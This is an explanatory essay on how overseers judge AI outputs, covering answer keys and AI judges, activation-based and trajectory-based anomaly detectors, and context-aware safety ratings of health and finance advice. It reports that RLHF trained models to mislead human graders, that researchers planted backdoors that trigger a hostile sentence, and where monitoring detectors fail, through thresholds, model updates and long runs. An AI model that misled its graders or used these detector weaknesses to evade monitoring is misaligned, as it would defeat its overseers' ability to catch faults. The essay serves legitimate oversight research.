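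Krumdick and colleagues conclude from the second row that people could verify keys written by a model instead of writing their own. That would save a lot of expert time, but the experiment doesn't quite test it, because the professionals who confirmed GPT-4o's answers had a human-written solution in front of them. People who have only the model's answer may be less careful. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* warns that people who see a machine's assessment before forming their own usually agree with it, even when it is wrong. A team that asks experts to approve a list of AI-written answers could therefore end up with an expert-approved key that contains the AI's mistakes. It would be safer to have the experts work out at least some of the answers before seeing the model's.

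A judge can also fail to follow its answer key. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and told 13 models to grade by the key they were given. Half of the answers matched the key, so guessing would score 50%. The task is easy for anyone who follows the instruction. These were the results on science questions with a randomly chosen replacement:

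| Judge | Accuracy with the original key | Accuracy with the replaced key |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% | 36.2% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3-30B with reasoning | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

A judge that knew every true answer and ignored the key would score 0% in the last column, because it would reject every answer that matched the key and accept every one that didn't. Llama's 36% is therefore a sign that it often graded by its own beliefs. When Lee and colleagues instead used a replacement that the judge believed, the drop almost vanished, so the judges were able to compare an answer with a key. More detailed instructions and worked examples didn't solve the problem.

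This failure may be largely a problem of older or simpler judges. Lee and colleagues say it persists in strong models, but in their results, models that reason before answering were less affected. GPT-5 lost no more than 2.8 percentage points on any of the four sets of questions.

A judge should follow the key only if the key is more reliable than the judge. If a fact has changed since the judge was trained, the judge should follow the key. But a judge that follows a correct key will probably follow a wrong one too, and some of the judges in the finance study rightly rejected keys that the researchers had altered. As judges follow keys more closely, mistakes in the keys will matter more. A simple precaution is to have the judge answer each question before it sees the key, and to have a person review the questions where the two answers differ. This won't find mistakes that the judge and the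 key share.

Many answer keys are correct but incomplete. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) examined answers to general-knowledge questions that others had graded against lists of acceptable answers. Their annotators, who looked up the facts without seeing the lists, judged about 30% of the answers marked wrong to be correct, and about 4% of the answers marked right to be incorrect. A match with the key was therefore good evidence that an answer was correct, but a mismatch was much weaker evidence of an error than it seemed.

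Feng and colleagues built a grader on this asymmetry. It accepts an answer that matches the list and otherwise checks it against a short note compiled from Wikipedia. The note is based only on the question, so a persuasive wrong answer can't influence which evidence the grader sees. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average shortfall in the scores of correct answers was 0.082, compared with 0.198 for a judge that had only the list. But the average score of wrong answers was also higher, at 0.073 compared with 0.027. Whether that is a good trade depends on how the overseer will use the answers and on the subject, since a note from Wikipedia can establish who won a race but not the median efficiency of a thousand solar cells.

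### Questions with several acceptable answers

Grading against a key may also penalize reasonable answers that differ from it. *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth* (2026) compared 137 financial models of 65 companies by professional analysts, with two or three independent models per company. It used one analyst's model as the key and graded another's model of the same company against it on nine quantities, such as forecast revenue and the implied share price. The median score was 0.33, which means a typical professional matched only about three of the other analyst's nine figures within the usual tolerances.

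An AI that scored 0.33 on such a test might be incompetent or as good as the analysts. Graders can't tell which from a single analyst's figures, but a range from several analysts could at least show which estimates fall outside what professionals consider reasonable.

The same thing can happen when a judge has both a key and the source. Kumar and colleagues found that giving judges of news summaries the original article raised their precision, the share of their complaints that pointed to a real error. Adding a correct reference summary removed 82% of that gain. Two good summaries of an article can include different facts, so a judge may mistake a harmless difference for an error. On questions with a single right answer, a reference helped.

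A rubric, which lists what a good answer should do, is less restrictive than a model answer. For long financial tasks, *FrontierFinance* (2026) reports that a rubric raised the correlation between an AI judge's scores and those of human experts from 0.204 to 0.627. Someone without financial expertise wrote the prompt for the quality scores, so a better prompt might have narrowed the gap. Scores from human graders who used the rubric had a correlation of 0.965 with the lead expert's, well above the AI judge's.

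### Human graders and official examiners

A key can also help people without specialist training grade more reliably. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), two of the researchers graded an AI's answers to legal questions using the official answers and the relevant legal documents. They considered specialized legal expertise unnecessary for the task, and their agreement was high, with a kappa of 0.88. This suggests that comparing the answers with the key required little interpretation. An AI judge agreed with the human graders on 88.3% of answers. When it disagreed, it nearly always rejected an answer that the humans had accepted, sometimes because the answer was consistent with the key but less specific.

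Essays are harder to grade than short answers, even with a reference. In Poland, candidates for the National Appeal Chamber, which rules on disputes over public contracts, take a multiple-choice test and then write a judgment on a practical case. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, had three models take the 2025 exam under the same conditions as the human candidates. The models did satisfactorily on the multiple-choice test, but none passed the written part. AI judges also graded the work, and their assessments often differed from the official committee's.

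The written answers contained invented material, incorrect citations of legal provisions and weak arguments. A grader who doesn't know the provisions can't easily spot a wrong citation, and a reference judgment won't always help, since another judgment may properly rely on different provisions. With only three models and one exam, the study can't establish how often AI judges make mistakes in law. It does show that good results in the researchers' own preliminary tests didn't guarantee a pass from official examiners.

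Specialists don't always agree, though. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) compared the grades that human examiners and AI judges gave the same answers from the Thai bar exam. Three human examiners gave one answer 1, 7 and 8 points. The examiner who gave 1 point objected that the candidate had left out the decisive provision, a rule protecting people who act in good faith. Three AI judges flagged the same omission but gave the answer 5.5, 6 and 5.5.

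The human average is 5.3, so comparing averages would make the AI judges look very accurate here, even though no examiner gave a mark close to theirs. The AI judges also agreed with each other much more than the examiners did, but that doesn't settle whether a candidate who leaves out the decisive provision should lose nearly all the marks. The profession would have to decide that before anyone could write a proper answer key.

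### Acting on the verdicts of a grader without a key

Training on human verdicts can go wrong in the same way as training against a weak AI judge. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains models to produce answers that people rate highly. They gave people three to ten minutes to decide whether answers were correct. After RLHF, the models were more convincing but no better at the tasks. People's rate of accepting wrong answers rose by about 24 percentage points on questions about long stories and 18 points on programming problems. The models are now old and the judges had little time, but the same thing could happen wherever graders can't tell right answers from wrong ones.

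Even feedback on a single draft can be harmful. Kumar and colleagues had a model write texts to meet particular constraints, then revise them in response to complaints from a judge that could not see the constraints. The share of constraints that the texts met fell from 84% to 70%, and further rounds of feedback made things worse. The share rose to 87% when the model was told only to revise, and to 90% when it was given an accurate list of the failed constraints.

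In the main version of this test, the judge saw nothing of the task, which is harsher than most real arrangements. But a judge that saw the user's request and lacked only the constraints did nearly as much damage. The model presumably treated the mistaken complaints as reliable and changed things that had been right. So an overseer without a baseline may do better to withhold detailed criticism.

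### When checking is easier than answering

One objection to emphasizing answer keys is that people can often check an answer they couldn't have produced. Few people can find the two prime numbers whose product is 8,633, but most can check that 89 and 97 work by multiplying them. The critics that helped weaker judges with programming tasks and puzzles were also better at checking answers than at producing them. If this were generally true, a weak overseer could supervise a strong AI without an answer key.

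An overseer can grade an answer without an answer key when the answer includes something to test. If a program should handle three nodes, the overseer can run it with three. Grading without a key also works fairly well when the task is to compare a text with its source. In tests by Kumar and colleagues, a small model that only checks whether one statement follows from another found about as many errors in such texts as a full language model did. The small model failed on summaries, which tend to paraphrase the source.

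Some answers can only be checked by doing the whole job again. To confirm the median efficiency of several hundred solar cells, a judge has to gather the records and calculate it. On questions about trends or comparisons between materials, Opus did no better than chance without the key, with a kappa of at most 0.09, compared with at least 0.90 with the key. The finance questions seem to be similar, since without a key the judges did poorly on the ones they couldn't answer themselves.

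Seeing how the AI reached its answer can make checking easier. When Han and colleagues showed Opus the database queries behind an answer, it identified some that calculated a mean where the question asked for a median. Without an answer key, the share of wrong database answers it accepted fell from 46.6% to 26.0%. With the key, it accepted less than 1%.

Many claims are also easier to refute than to confirm. If an AI names the most efficient cell ever reported, a single paper with a higher figure proves it wrong, while confirming it requires searching all the papers. Similarly, one customer's phone number on a public page is enough to show that the shop owner's program is unsafe. The owner could recognize that without reading any code, but would have to know where to look.

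## Detectors that learn the normal behaviour of an AI system

An overseer who can't check an AI's answer may still be able to check how the AI arrived at it. As a language model processes a question, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations. Developers can record activations even though they understand little of what most of them represent. In mechanistic anomaly detection, which the researcher Paul Christiano described in 2022, an overseer records the activations on trusted cases, where the model is behaving as it should. A detector then flags new cases in which the activations look different. Proponents hope that the overseer can collect trusted cases from questions that are easy to check, and use the detector on those that are too hard to check.

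An alarm means that the model worked in an unusual way, not that its answer is wrong. Even a perfect detector of this kind will not raise an alarm if the model makes a mistake by its usual method.

### Distance from the trusted cases

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) ran an early test in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained models to answer correctly when a question included the name Alice and to make a particular mistake when it included the name Bob. In the addition task, the models learned to add one to the first digit of the sum when the name was Bob, so they would answer 36 for 12 + 14. The detector had to pick out the questions with Bob's name without having seen any beforehand.

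For each layer, the researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the layer's activations and estimates whether a statement is true. They used only easy questions with Alice's name. A model with 32 layers then gives 32 numbers for each question, one per probe. From these lists of numbers the researchers calculated the average, μ, and the covariance matrix, Σ, which describes how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. This amounts to fitting a Gaussian, or bell curve, in many dimensions. The score of a new question, with probe outputs x, is its Mahalanobis distance from the average:

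distance = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

Suppose there are only two probes, whose outputs average zero and vary independently with variances of 1 and 4. The point (3, 0) scores √(9/1) = 3, and the point (0, 3) scores √(9/4) = 1.5. Both are three units from the average, but the second probe's output normally varies more, so a 3 from that probe is less surprising.

The formula also gives higher scores to unusual combinations of outputs. If both variances are 1 and the two outputs usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.8, then (2, 2) scores 2.1 and (2, −2) scores 6.3. None of these outputs is very unusual by itself, but the second pair scores higher because one layer's output is high while the other's is low.

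### When all the trusted cases are easy

People can vouch for a model's behaviour mainly on easy or familiar tasks, but a legitimate hard task may also make the model work differently. When the backup agent deletes old copies during a move to a new data centre, its internal activity will probably differ from its activity on an ordinary night, whether or not it is right to delete them.

Mallen and colleagues designed their test so that difficulty alone could not distinguish Bob's questions from Alice's. The trusted set was the easiest quarter of Alice's questions, and the detector had to separate Bob's hardest quarter from Alice's hardest quarter, both of which were harder than anything in the trusted set. With the best probes, the average AUC across eleven sets of questions was 0.95. The AUC was nearly perfect on most sets and lower on three where the models had barely learned to treat the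 two names differently.

The AUC measures only whether Bob's questions rank above Alice's. An overseer also has to choose a threshold, the score above which a question is flagged. Suppose the easy questions score up to 3, Alice's hard questions 5 to 7 and Bob's hard questions 8 to 10. The AUC is a perfect 1, but an overseer who has only the easy questions might set the threshold just above 3 and flag every hard question, including all of Alice's. Mallen and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the threshold may be difficult in this situation. The overseer could use a few legitimate hard cases to set it, but someone would first have to confirm that they are legitimate.

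### More names and another generation of models

In the 2023 experiment, a detector could also succeed by reacting to an unfamiliar name, because all the trusted questions contained the name Alice and none of the anomalous ones did. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) replaced the two names with 16 that called for correct answers and 16 that called for the faulty rule. The trusted set used only four of the names that called for correct answers, and the hard test questions used names that were new to the detector. Detection became harder on nearly every task, often much harder.

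They tried many combinations of internal measurements and scoring rules on two models. The table shows the average AUC over these detectors.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Five kinds of arithmetic | 0.86–0.96 | 0.89–0.97 |
| Whether a city has over 30,000 people | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Whether a city is in the northern hemisphere | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Whether one sentence implies or contradicts another | 0.74 | 0.53 |
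| Whether a review is positive or negative | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.42 |

Johnston and colleagues concluded that no detector was effective across all models and tasks. Some of the low scores are weak evidence against the detectors, because Llama had barely learned to behave differently for the two groups of names on the hemisphere, sentence and science tasks, which left little to detect. But Llama had learned to do so on the population and review tasks, and detection there was still close to guessing.

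The population task also shows how much easy and hard cases can differ by accident. The researchers had counted large cities as easy, so the correct answer was "yes" for all the easy questions and "no" for all the hard ones. Detectors worked despite this in Mistral but not in Llama. From the arithmetic scores alone, the method would have seemed ready for use on both models.

Running several detectors side by side would not have helped much, because most activation-based detectors succeeded and failed on the same tasks, with correlations of 0.97 and 0.99 between some pairs. Letting detectors learn from unlabelled test questions as well as trusted ones helped. The best such detector averaged 0.94 on Mistral and 0.79 on Llama, compared with 0.85 and 0.76 for the best detectors that learned only from trusted questions. However, anomalies were common in the test questions, which probably made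 them easier to learn from than a log in which one run in thousands is bad.

Bob's faulty rule sometimes gives the right answer. On Mistral, the Mahalanobis detector had an AUC of 0.83 on questions where the faulty rule and the correct method agreed, and 0.79 where they disagreed. Flagging both kinds of question was correct, since the model was following a different rule in both cases. But an overseer who only wants to catch wrong answers would count many of these alarms as false.

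### Cases that react to the same changes

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, tried a different kind of measurement. They make many small random changes to the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. After each change, they measure the loss on every case, which is roughly how unlikely the altered model finds the original model's answer. If two cases depend on the same parts of the model, their losses should rise and fall together. The score of a new case x is

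score(x) = average, over trusted cases z, of the correlation between loss(z) and loss(x)

and a low score signals an anomaly. Suppose that after four changes the losses on a trusted case are 1, 3, 2 and 4. A new case with losses of 2, 6, 4 and 8 has a correlation of 1 with it, while one with losses of 6, 4, 4 and 6 has a correlation of 0. The method needs no correct answer for the new case, because it uses the answer that the model itself gave.

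Most of the tests used backdoors, hidden behaviours that a trigger switches on. The researchers trained language models to reply with a fixed hostile sentence when the trigger appeared, and compared their method with four detectors based on activations. The table shows the AUC.

| Model and trigger | Mahalanobis distance | Best of the four | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, a fixed tag, early in training | 0.78 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
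| Gemma 2 2B, a fixed tag, later in training | 0.94 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, a fixed tag, later in training | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Gemma 2 2B, a user whose biography describes a software engineer | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.98 |

The improvement is large when the trigger is a fact about the user that the model has to infer. But the new detector took about 12 seconds to score one case on Gemma and 26 on Llama, while the older detectors took about a tenth of a second on Gemma. Keenan and colleagues suggest running a faster detector first and using the slow one to confirm its alarms.

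These results leave the problem of hard tasks open. Keenan and colleagues tried one of the Alice and Bob addition models and separated the two names perfectly, but the test questions were no harder than the trusted ones. They also used a version of the method that compares all the test cases with one another, which is impossible for an overseer who must judge each case as it arrives.

Keenan and colleagues explain that a backdoor that leaves ordinary performance intact has to rely mostly on aspects of the model that ordinary cases hardly depend on, so losses on backdoor cases move independently of losses on ordinary ones. A legitimate task that calls on a rarely used skill might look the same to the detector. In tests with images, a variant of the method separated unfamiliar kinds of picture from familiar ones with an AUC between 0.77 and 0.94. That is a success on a benchmark for spotting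 unfamiliar pictures, but it would mean false alarms for an overseer who wants unfamiliar but harmless cases to pass. Keenan and colleagues mention setting the threshold so that, for instance, 5% of trusted cases raise an alarm, but the false alarm rate will stay near 5% only while legitimate new cases resemble the trusted ones.

### Detectors for records of an agent's actions

A company that rents its AI from a developer usually can't see activations, but it can log which tools an agent uses, in what order and with what results. Three recent detectors work on such logs: *TrajAD* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), *Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) and *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025).

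| Detector | Normal examples | Anomalies in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| TrajAD | Expert demonstrations from the AgentBank collection, which a model had screened for sound reasoning | Synthetic: errors planted in the same demonstrations |
| Trajectory Guard | Harmless runs from two public datasets, Galileo and AgentAlign | Synthetic: one to three bad steps that GPT-5 added to normal runs. Also two outside collections of attacks and failures |
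| TraceAegis | Earlier normal runs of the same agent, in healthcare and company purchasing | Runs in the team's own benchmark that break the usual order or don't make sense. Also attacks staged by a company's security testers |

TraceAegis comes closest to recording one agent's ordinary behaviour. In one example, a clinic's agent looks up a patient's symptoms, analyses the description and then recommends departments. The detector learns from past runs that the first two steps come in that order and that the departments may follow in any order. For a patient with ankle pain and psychological distress, the agent can recommend orthopaedics and psychiatry in either order. Picking a department before looking up the symptoms breaks the learned order. If the agent sends a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department, the run follows a familiar order but fails a separate check on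 meaning. With 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal runs for each agent, TraceAegis had an F1 score of 0.93 for the healthcare agent and 0.96 for a purchasing agent.

Trajectory Guard learns from normal runs to judge whether a plan suits its task and whether its steps form a sensible sequence. In one telecom task, GPT-5 had added the step "Search for new applications to download" to a list of requests about phone lines and roaming. The detector caught 91% of such runs, and 94% of its alarms were right, which implies that it flagged about 5% of good runs. But the test had nearly as many bad runs as good ones. If only one run in 1,000 were bad, about one alarm in fifty would be right.

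General-purpose detectors did much worse on the same runs. Two of them, One-Class SVM and Isolation Forest, had F1 scores of 0.55 and 0.53, below the 0.63 that a detector would get by flagging everything. Advani attributes the low scores to the detectors working from an average of all the steps in a run, in which one bad step hardly shows.

On the outside collections, Trajectory Guard caught 86% of 3,802 runs from a security benchmark and 92% of 184 failures by teams of agents. Neither test included normal runs, so the false alarm rate on these collections is unknown. The outside records also came from different systems than the training examples, and the detector might have flagged normal runs from those systems just as often. The main test shows some sign of this weakness, with F1 falling from 0.96 on runs of two to five steps to 0.87 on runs of more than ten. Advani attributes the drop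 to long, valid runs that the detector reconstructs badly, which means a legitimate task can look suspicious just because it is long.

TrajAD learns from faulty runs as well as normal ones. It is a small language model trained on about 57,000 labelled runs, half of them with planted errors such as a wrong tool, a pointless loop or a failure to stop when the task was finished. Training raised its macro-F1 from 70% to 82%, and it located and described the error correctly 54% of the time, up from 6%. A version trained without tasks in simulated physical surroundings detected errors in those tasks almost as well as one trained with them (83.1% against 83.8%), but it was worse at locating the errors.

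That result may not mean TrajAD learned a general sense of what an error is, because the same procedure had planted the errors in every field. After planting each error, the developers had another language model write the rest of the run, so TrajAD could have learned to recognize that model's writing along with the errors. People who reviewed 500 samples agreed with about 95% of the labels, which shows that the errors were real but not that they resemble the ones agents make by themselves.

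### Do agents have a normal way of working?

All these detectors assume that an agent's normal behaviour is regular enough to learn. The most extensive evidence comes from *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (Zhao, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which collected 345,667 records of agents at work and analysed 27,803 of them. The sample covered 80 models, 12 kinds of task and 50 harnesses, the software set-ups that connect a model to its tools.

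They described each run by 318 features. Some concern actions, such as how often an agent plans or what it tends to do after planning. Others concern language, such as how often it writes "we". After subtracting the average effects of each task and harness, they put every feature through three tests:

| Test | Features left |
|---|---|
| All candidates | 318 |
| The same model on the same task gives similar averages in two random halves of its runs | 179 |
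| Differences between models carry over from one kind of task to another | 118 |
| Models differ enough for the feature to tell them apart | 79 |

So stable norms exist for only about a quarter of the features, and they are specific to particular models rather than shared by agents in general. Runs of the same model also vary widely. Differences between models accounted for 49% of the remaining variation in the use of "we", the most distinctive feature, and 36% in the most distinctive feature of actions. The rest was variation among runs of the same model. A single run can therefore differ greatly from its model's average without anything being wrong.

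The norms for actions are less certain than those for language, because a language model labelled the actions. A person who labelled 56 of the same steps agreed with the model only weakly (kappa 0.30). Word counts don't have this problem, but they are further from what an overseer cares about, since an agent can delete the wrong files while writing in its usual style.

Zhao and colleagues found these norms by first removing the effects of task and harness, which they could estimate because many models had done the same kinds of work. A company with a single agent faces another difficulty because it can't make this comparison. If its agent takes on a new kind of task and starts to plan twice as much, the company can't tell how much of the change comes from the task.

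### When the model changes

Developers replace their models often, and normal behaviour changes with them. In Zhao's data, newer models planned more and less often wrote as though they were working alongside the reader. The changes can be abrupt. Zhao and colleagues scored each model on six traits, in units of the standard deviation across models. From Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, the score for planning rose from 0.19 to 1.98, while the score for cheerful narration ("let me check") fell from 1.18 to −0.79. Some of this may be noise, because Claude Opus 4.5 appears twice in the data, apparently under two names, and its two entries differ by about 0.7 on each of these traits. But the shifts in Sonnet are more than twice as large.

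A rough calculation shows what this could do to a detector. Take the share of an agent's actions that are planning, for which 24% of the variation is between models and 76% between runs of the same model. A shift of 1.8 standard deviations on the scale of models equals

1.8 × √(0.24 / 0.76) ≈ 1.0

standard deviation on the scale of single runs. Suppose a detector flags runs more than three standard deviations from the old average. If the share follows a bell curve, the detector flagged 0.3% of normal runs before the update and flags 2.3% afterwards, about eight times as many, although nothing has gone wrong. It also becomes less sensitive in the other direction. A run in which the new model plans as little as the old one did may be a sign of trouble, but it matches the old norm exactly. Zhao and colleagues measured agents and not detectors, so their data can't show how large these effects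 are in practice.

Detectors that use internal activity need to be refitted after an update, because the old averages and covariances describe activations in a different network. The overseer can put the same trusted questions to the new model, check that it still answers them properly and fit the detector again. This takes fairly little work when the questions are easy.

Records of actions are harder to replace. When the company switches models, it has a long log of the old model's work but none of the new one's. It could retrain the detector on the new model's first few weeks of work, but the detector would then learn to treat any fault the model already had as normal. The company could get some records earlier by running the new model on past tasks in a test copy of its systems, but someone would still have to judge whether each difference from the old model was an improvement or a fault.

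Adding new records without removing the old ones also has a drawback. In TraceAegis, further runs can reveal new relationships between tools but can't cancel those already learned. Suppose the clinic's new model reads symptoms well enough to skip the lookup. Its runs may set off alarms until someone adds them to the normal examples. The detector will then accept runs with or without the lookup, even if the clinic later decides that no patient should be sorted using the lookup.

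## Judging advice to a person whose circumstances are unknown

A detector that has learned how an AI system normally works can't show whether the system's advice is safe, because safety also depends on who follows the advice. Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to lose weight without going to a gym, and it suggests eating a little less, walking more and weighing in once or twice a week. Most adults could follow this safely, but for a 17-year-old who has recently regained weight after anorexia, cutting calories and tracking weight could trigger a relapse.

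An evaluator who sees only the question and the answer doesn't know who is asking, and can at best rate the advice for the whole group of people who ask that question. If the advice is harmless to 98 in 100 of them and dangerous to the other two, "safe" may be a fair rating for the group, but it is wrong for those two. An evaluator who pictures an ordinary adult doesn't consider those two at all.

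In context-blind evaluation, the evaluator rates a response without information about the person who received it, while in context-aware evaluation, the evaluator has that information. Rating the same response both ways shows how much the information matters.

### Advice for 72 imaginary clients

In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for advice on health and personal finance. They prepared 48 questions that anyone might ask, such as how to tell whether a house is too expensive. Professionals in the two fields invented clients and described each one by 14 factors, including age, income, debt, health and family. The researchers kept 72 of these profiles, 24 each at low, medium and high vulnerability. A highly vulnerable client had several problems at once, such as illness, debt and isolation.

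GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the questions without any information about the clients. OpenAI's o3 then rated the answers from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), first without the client's profile and then with it. It had no reference answers to check its ratings against.

| Answers from | No profile | Low vulnerability | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, finance | 5.0 | 5.8 | 4.9 | 3.2 |
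| Claude Sonnet 4, finance | 4.6 | 5.4 | 4.4 | 2.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, finance | 4.9 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5, health | 5.1 | 5.4 | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, health | 5.0 | 5.1 | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, health | 5.1 | 5.3 | 4.2 | 2.9 |

For highly vulnerable clients, the ratings fell from about 5 ("safe") to about 3 ("somewhat unsafe"). The ratings without a profile were always between those for low and medium vulnerability, as one would expect if the judge were rating the advice for an average person.

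The 17-year-old recovering from anorexia is one of the 72 clients. The answer told people with a history of disordered eating to consult a professional, but only at the end, after detailed instructions for cutting calories and tracking weight. A low rating seems right. It seems harsher in the other case that Kempermann and colleagues describe, a single father who earns $18,000 a year, owes $3,500 on credit cards and has inherited a small sum. They object that the answer told him to put the money in savings while he decided, although savings earn about 4% and card debt costs over 20%. But on $3,500 the difference is about $47 a month, and the same answer went on to recommend paying off expensive debt.

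### When people describe themselves

People who ask for advice often mention something about themselves. Kempermann and colleagues therefore added one, three or five facts from the profile to each question and collected new answers. In one version, they chose the facts professionals considered most relevant to safe advice, and in the other, the facts regular chatbot users said they would be most likely to mention.

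Five relevant facts narrowed the gap between the context-blind and context-aware ratings but did not close it. For highly vulnerable clients, the average gap fell from 1.7–1.9 points to 0.7–0.9 in finance, and from just over 2 points to 1.3–1.4 in health. Choosing the facts that users would mention made no significant difference. On health questions, the users' top five and the professionals' top five had 4.5 facts in common on average, so people mentioning the wrong things can't explain the remaining gap.

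Part of the explanation may be that the judge still had more information than the model. It had all 14 factors, and some dangers come from a combination of them. An income of $18,000, for example, is less risky for someone with savings and no children. A model can also be given a fact and fail to act on it, for instance by adjusting its tone without adding a warning.

The rating method may account for some of the remaining distance. The distance counts differences in either direction, so it can't reach zero if the judge's ratings vary at all. With five facts in the question, the distance was still 0.7–0.8 points for clients with low vulnerability, about the same as for highly vulnerable clients in finance. The judge's instructions also allowed it to take a point off for any highly vulnerable client, and a better answer might not have prevented that.

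### Real conversations from four countries

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, applied the same rating scale to real people's ChatGPT conversations. Their 1,252 participants lived in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan and agreed to share their full ChatGPT histories. Of these participants, 754 had conversations about health, 15,555 in total. Gemini 3.1 Pro rated ChatGPT's messages, and each conversation received the rating of its worst message. In each country, between 21% and 26% of the health conversations were rated 3 or below, which Roy Chowdhury and Garimella counted as high-risk.

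For the context-aware ratings, another model went through each user's earlier conversations and listed lasting facts that might affect their health, such as chronic conditions, habits and family situation. It found such facts for 5,657 of the health conversations, from 427 users. Taking them into account raised the high-risk share by 13 to 17 percentage points, depending on the country. The table gives approximate counts for all four countries, calculated from the published percentages.

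| | Low-risk with the profile | High-risk with the profile |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk without it | 2,970 | 1,030 |
| High-risk without it | 150 | 1,510 |

About one in four of the conversations that looked safe alone were rated high-risk once the judge knew the user's circumstances. If those context-aware verdicts are correct, the context-blind judge caught only 59% of the high-risk conversations, even though it could see up to five earlier exchanges from the same conversation. Its false alarm rate would be 5%, which suggests it was cautious about flagging risk.

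Risk ratings changed most for conversations about fitness. These were rated among the safest without the user's profile, but the share rated high-risk rose by 26 to 30 percentage points when the judge had it. In one, ChatGPT recommended heavy lifting and core exercises, which the judge without the profile rated a minor risk. The user had previously mentioned surgery on the small intestine, so the exercises could have caused a hernia. In a conversation on a different topic, ChatGPT gave friendly advice on becoming closer to a relative who, according to an earlier conversation, had abused the user in childhood.

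These ratings are of the advice and don't show that ChatGPT ignored something it knew. The histories go back to December 2022, when ChatGPT carried nothing over from one conversation to the next. The one-in-four figure also describes people who repeatedly talk to ChatGPT about their health. Their conversations were rated riskier than the rest even without profiles.

### How much the judge's instructions could add

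In both studies, the context-aware judge, unlike the context-blind judge, was told that highly vulnerable users "may score 1 point lower" than the other rules suggest and that users with low vulnerability may score one point higher. Some of the gap could therefore come from this instruction and not from anything the judge noticed about the advice.

In the first study, ratings for highly vulnerable clients fell by 1.8 to 2.2 points. If the judge deducted the extra point every time, the rule would account for about half of the fall. It could account for the entire rise in ratings for clients with low vulnerability, which was always less than a point. The medium-vulnerability group is more informative because neither half of the rule clearly applies to it. Ratings of health advice for this group still fell by 0.5 to 1.0 points, but ratings of financial advice fell by no more than 0.3.

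The first study also changed the descriptions of the scores. In the context-aware version, generic advice that ignores a user's constraints has a "moderate" likelihood of harm, and generic safeguards get no more than 4 out of 7. The models knew nothing about the clients, so they could give only generic advice. The rating therefore partly measures how well the advice was tailored, even though untailored advice can be harmless. The descriptions are still defensible, because a general warning protects people less if it doesn't mention their particular danger.

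Roy Chowdhury and Garimella kept the descriptions the same in both versions, which makes their comparison cleaner. The average rating fell by 0.58 to 0.73 points, and between 34% and 41% of conversations received a lower rating. If each of these conversations had lost one point to the rule, the rule would account for 0.34 to 0.41 points, a little over half of the fall. Because each conversation is rated by its worst message, the judge could lower this many ratings by applying the rule to only a small share of messages. If it applied the rule to a random one in ten messages, a conversation of ten equally rated messages would have a 65% chance of losing a point.

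The high-risk share is more sensitive to the rule than the average is, because every conversation rated 4 becomes high-risk when it loses a single point. But the rule can't explain the largest changes. Of the 1,757 conversations that scored a perfect 7 without the profile, 11.4% dropped to 3 or below, a loss of at least four points.

The researchers tested for this problem. The judge rates the likelihood of harm, its severity and the adequacy of safeguards before it gives an overall rating, and the one-point rule applies only to that last rating. With the profile, the first three ratings moved towards greater risk in all four countries. Likelihood moved most and severity least, which makes sense if a profile mainly shows whether a danger applies to the person. Changes in these three ratings accounted for 87.5% of the variation in how much the overall rating changed.

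The changes in the separate ratings are good evidence that the rule isn't responsible for everything. The 87.5% figure is weaker evidence, because a judge that took an extra point off every conversation would produce exactly the same variation. The judge also had to consider how the user's age, habits, health, family and finances might each add to the risk, and a model told to look for extra risks will probably find some. Running the judge again without the rule would show how much the rule contributed. Another useful test would be to give the judge the profile of a healthy person with no relevant problems, since the ratings should then stay about the same.

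Neither study had experts check the context-aware verdicts. In the second study, one author read 128 conversations that the context-blind judge had rated high-risk and found a specific fault in each, but knew the rating while reading. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (Afrasyab, 2026) shows why an expert check matters. Three physicians assessed whether clinical answers were dangerously overconfident, without seeing an AI judge's verdicts on the same answers. The judge had caught every answer they considered unsafe, but had also flagged 45% of the safe ones. With that false alarm rate, a judge would rate 45% of conversations high-risk even if all of them were safe, and 45% is also the share that Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found with profiles. Their judge was a larger model with a different task, so its false alarm rate may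 be far lower, but nobody has measured it.

The second study also used the first study's scale and rule, so it does not independently confirm the first. Together, the two studies strongly support the claim that ratings made without knowing a person's circumstances miss serious dangers to some people. The estimate of one in four is much less certain.

### Personal and population baselines

The profiles in these studies contain facts about people, such as an illness or a debt. An overseer can also compare a person's present behaviour with their usual behaviour, which is their personal baseline. A population baseline is what is usual among people in general.

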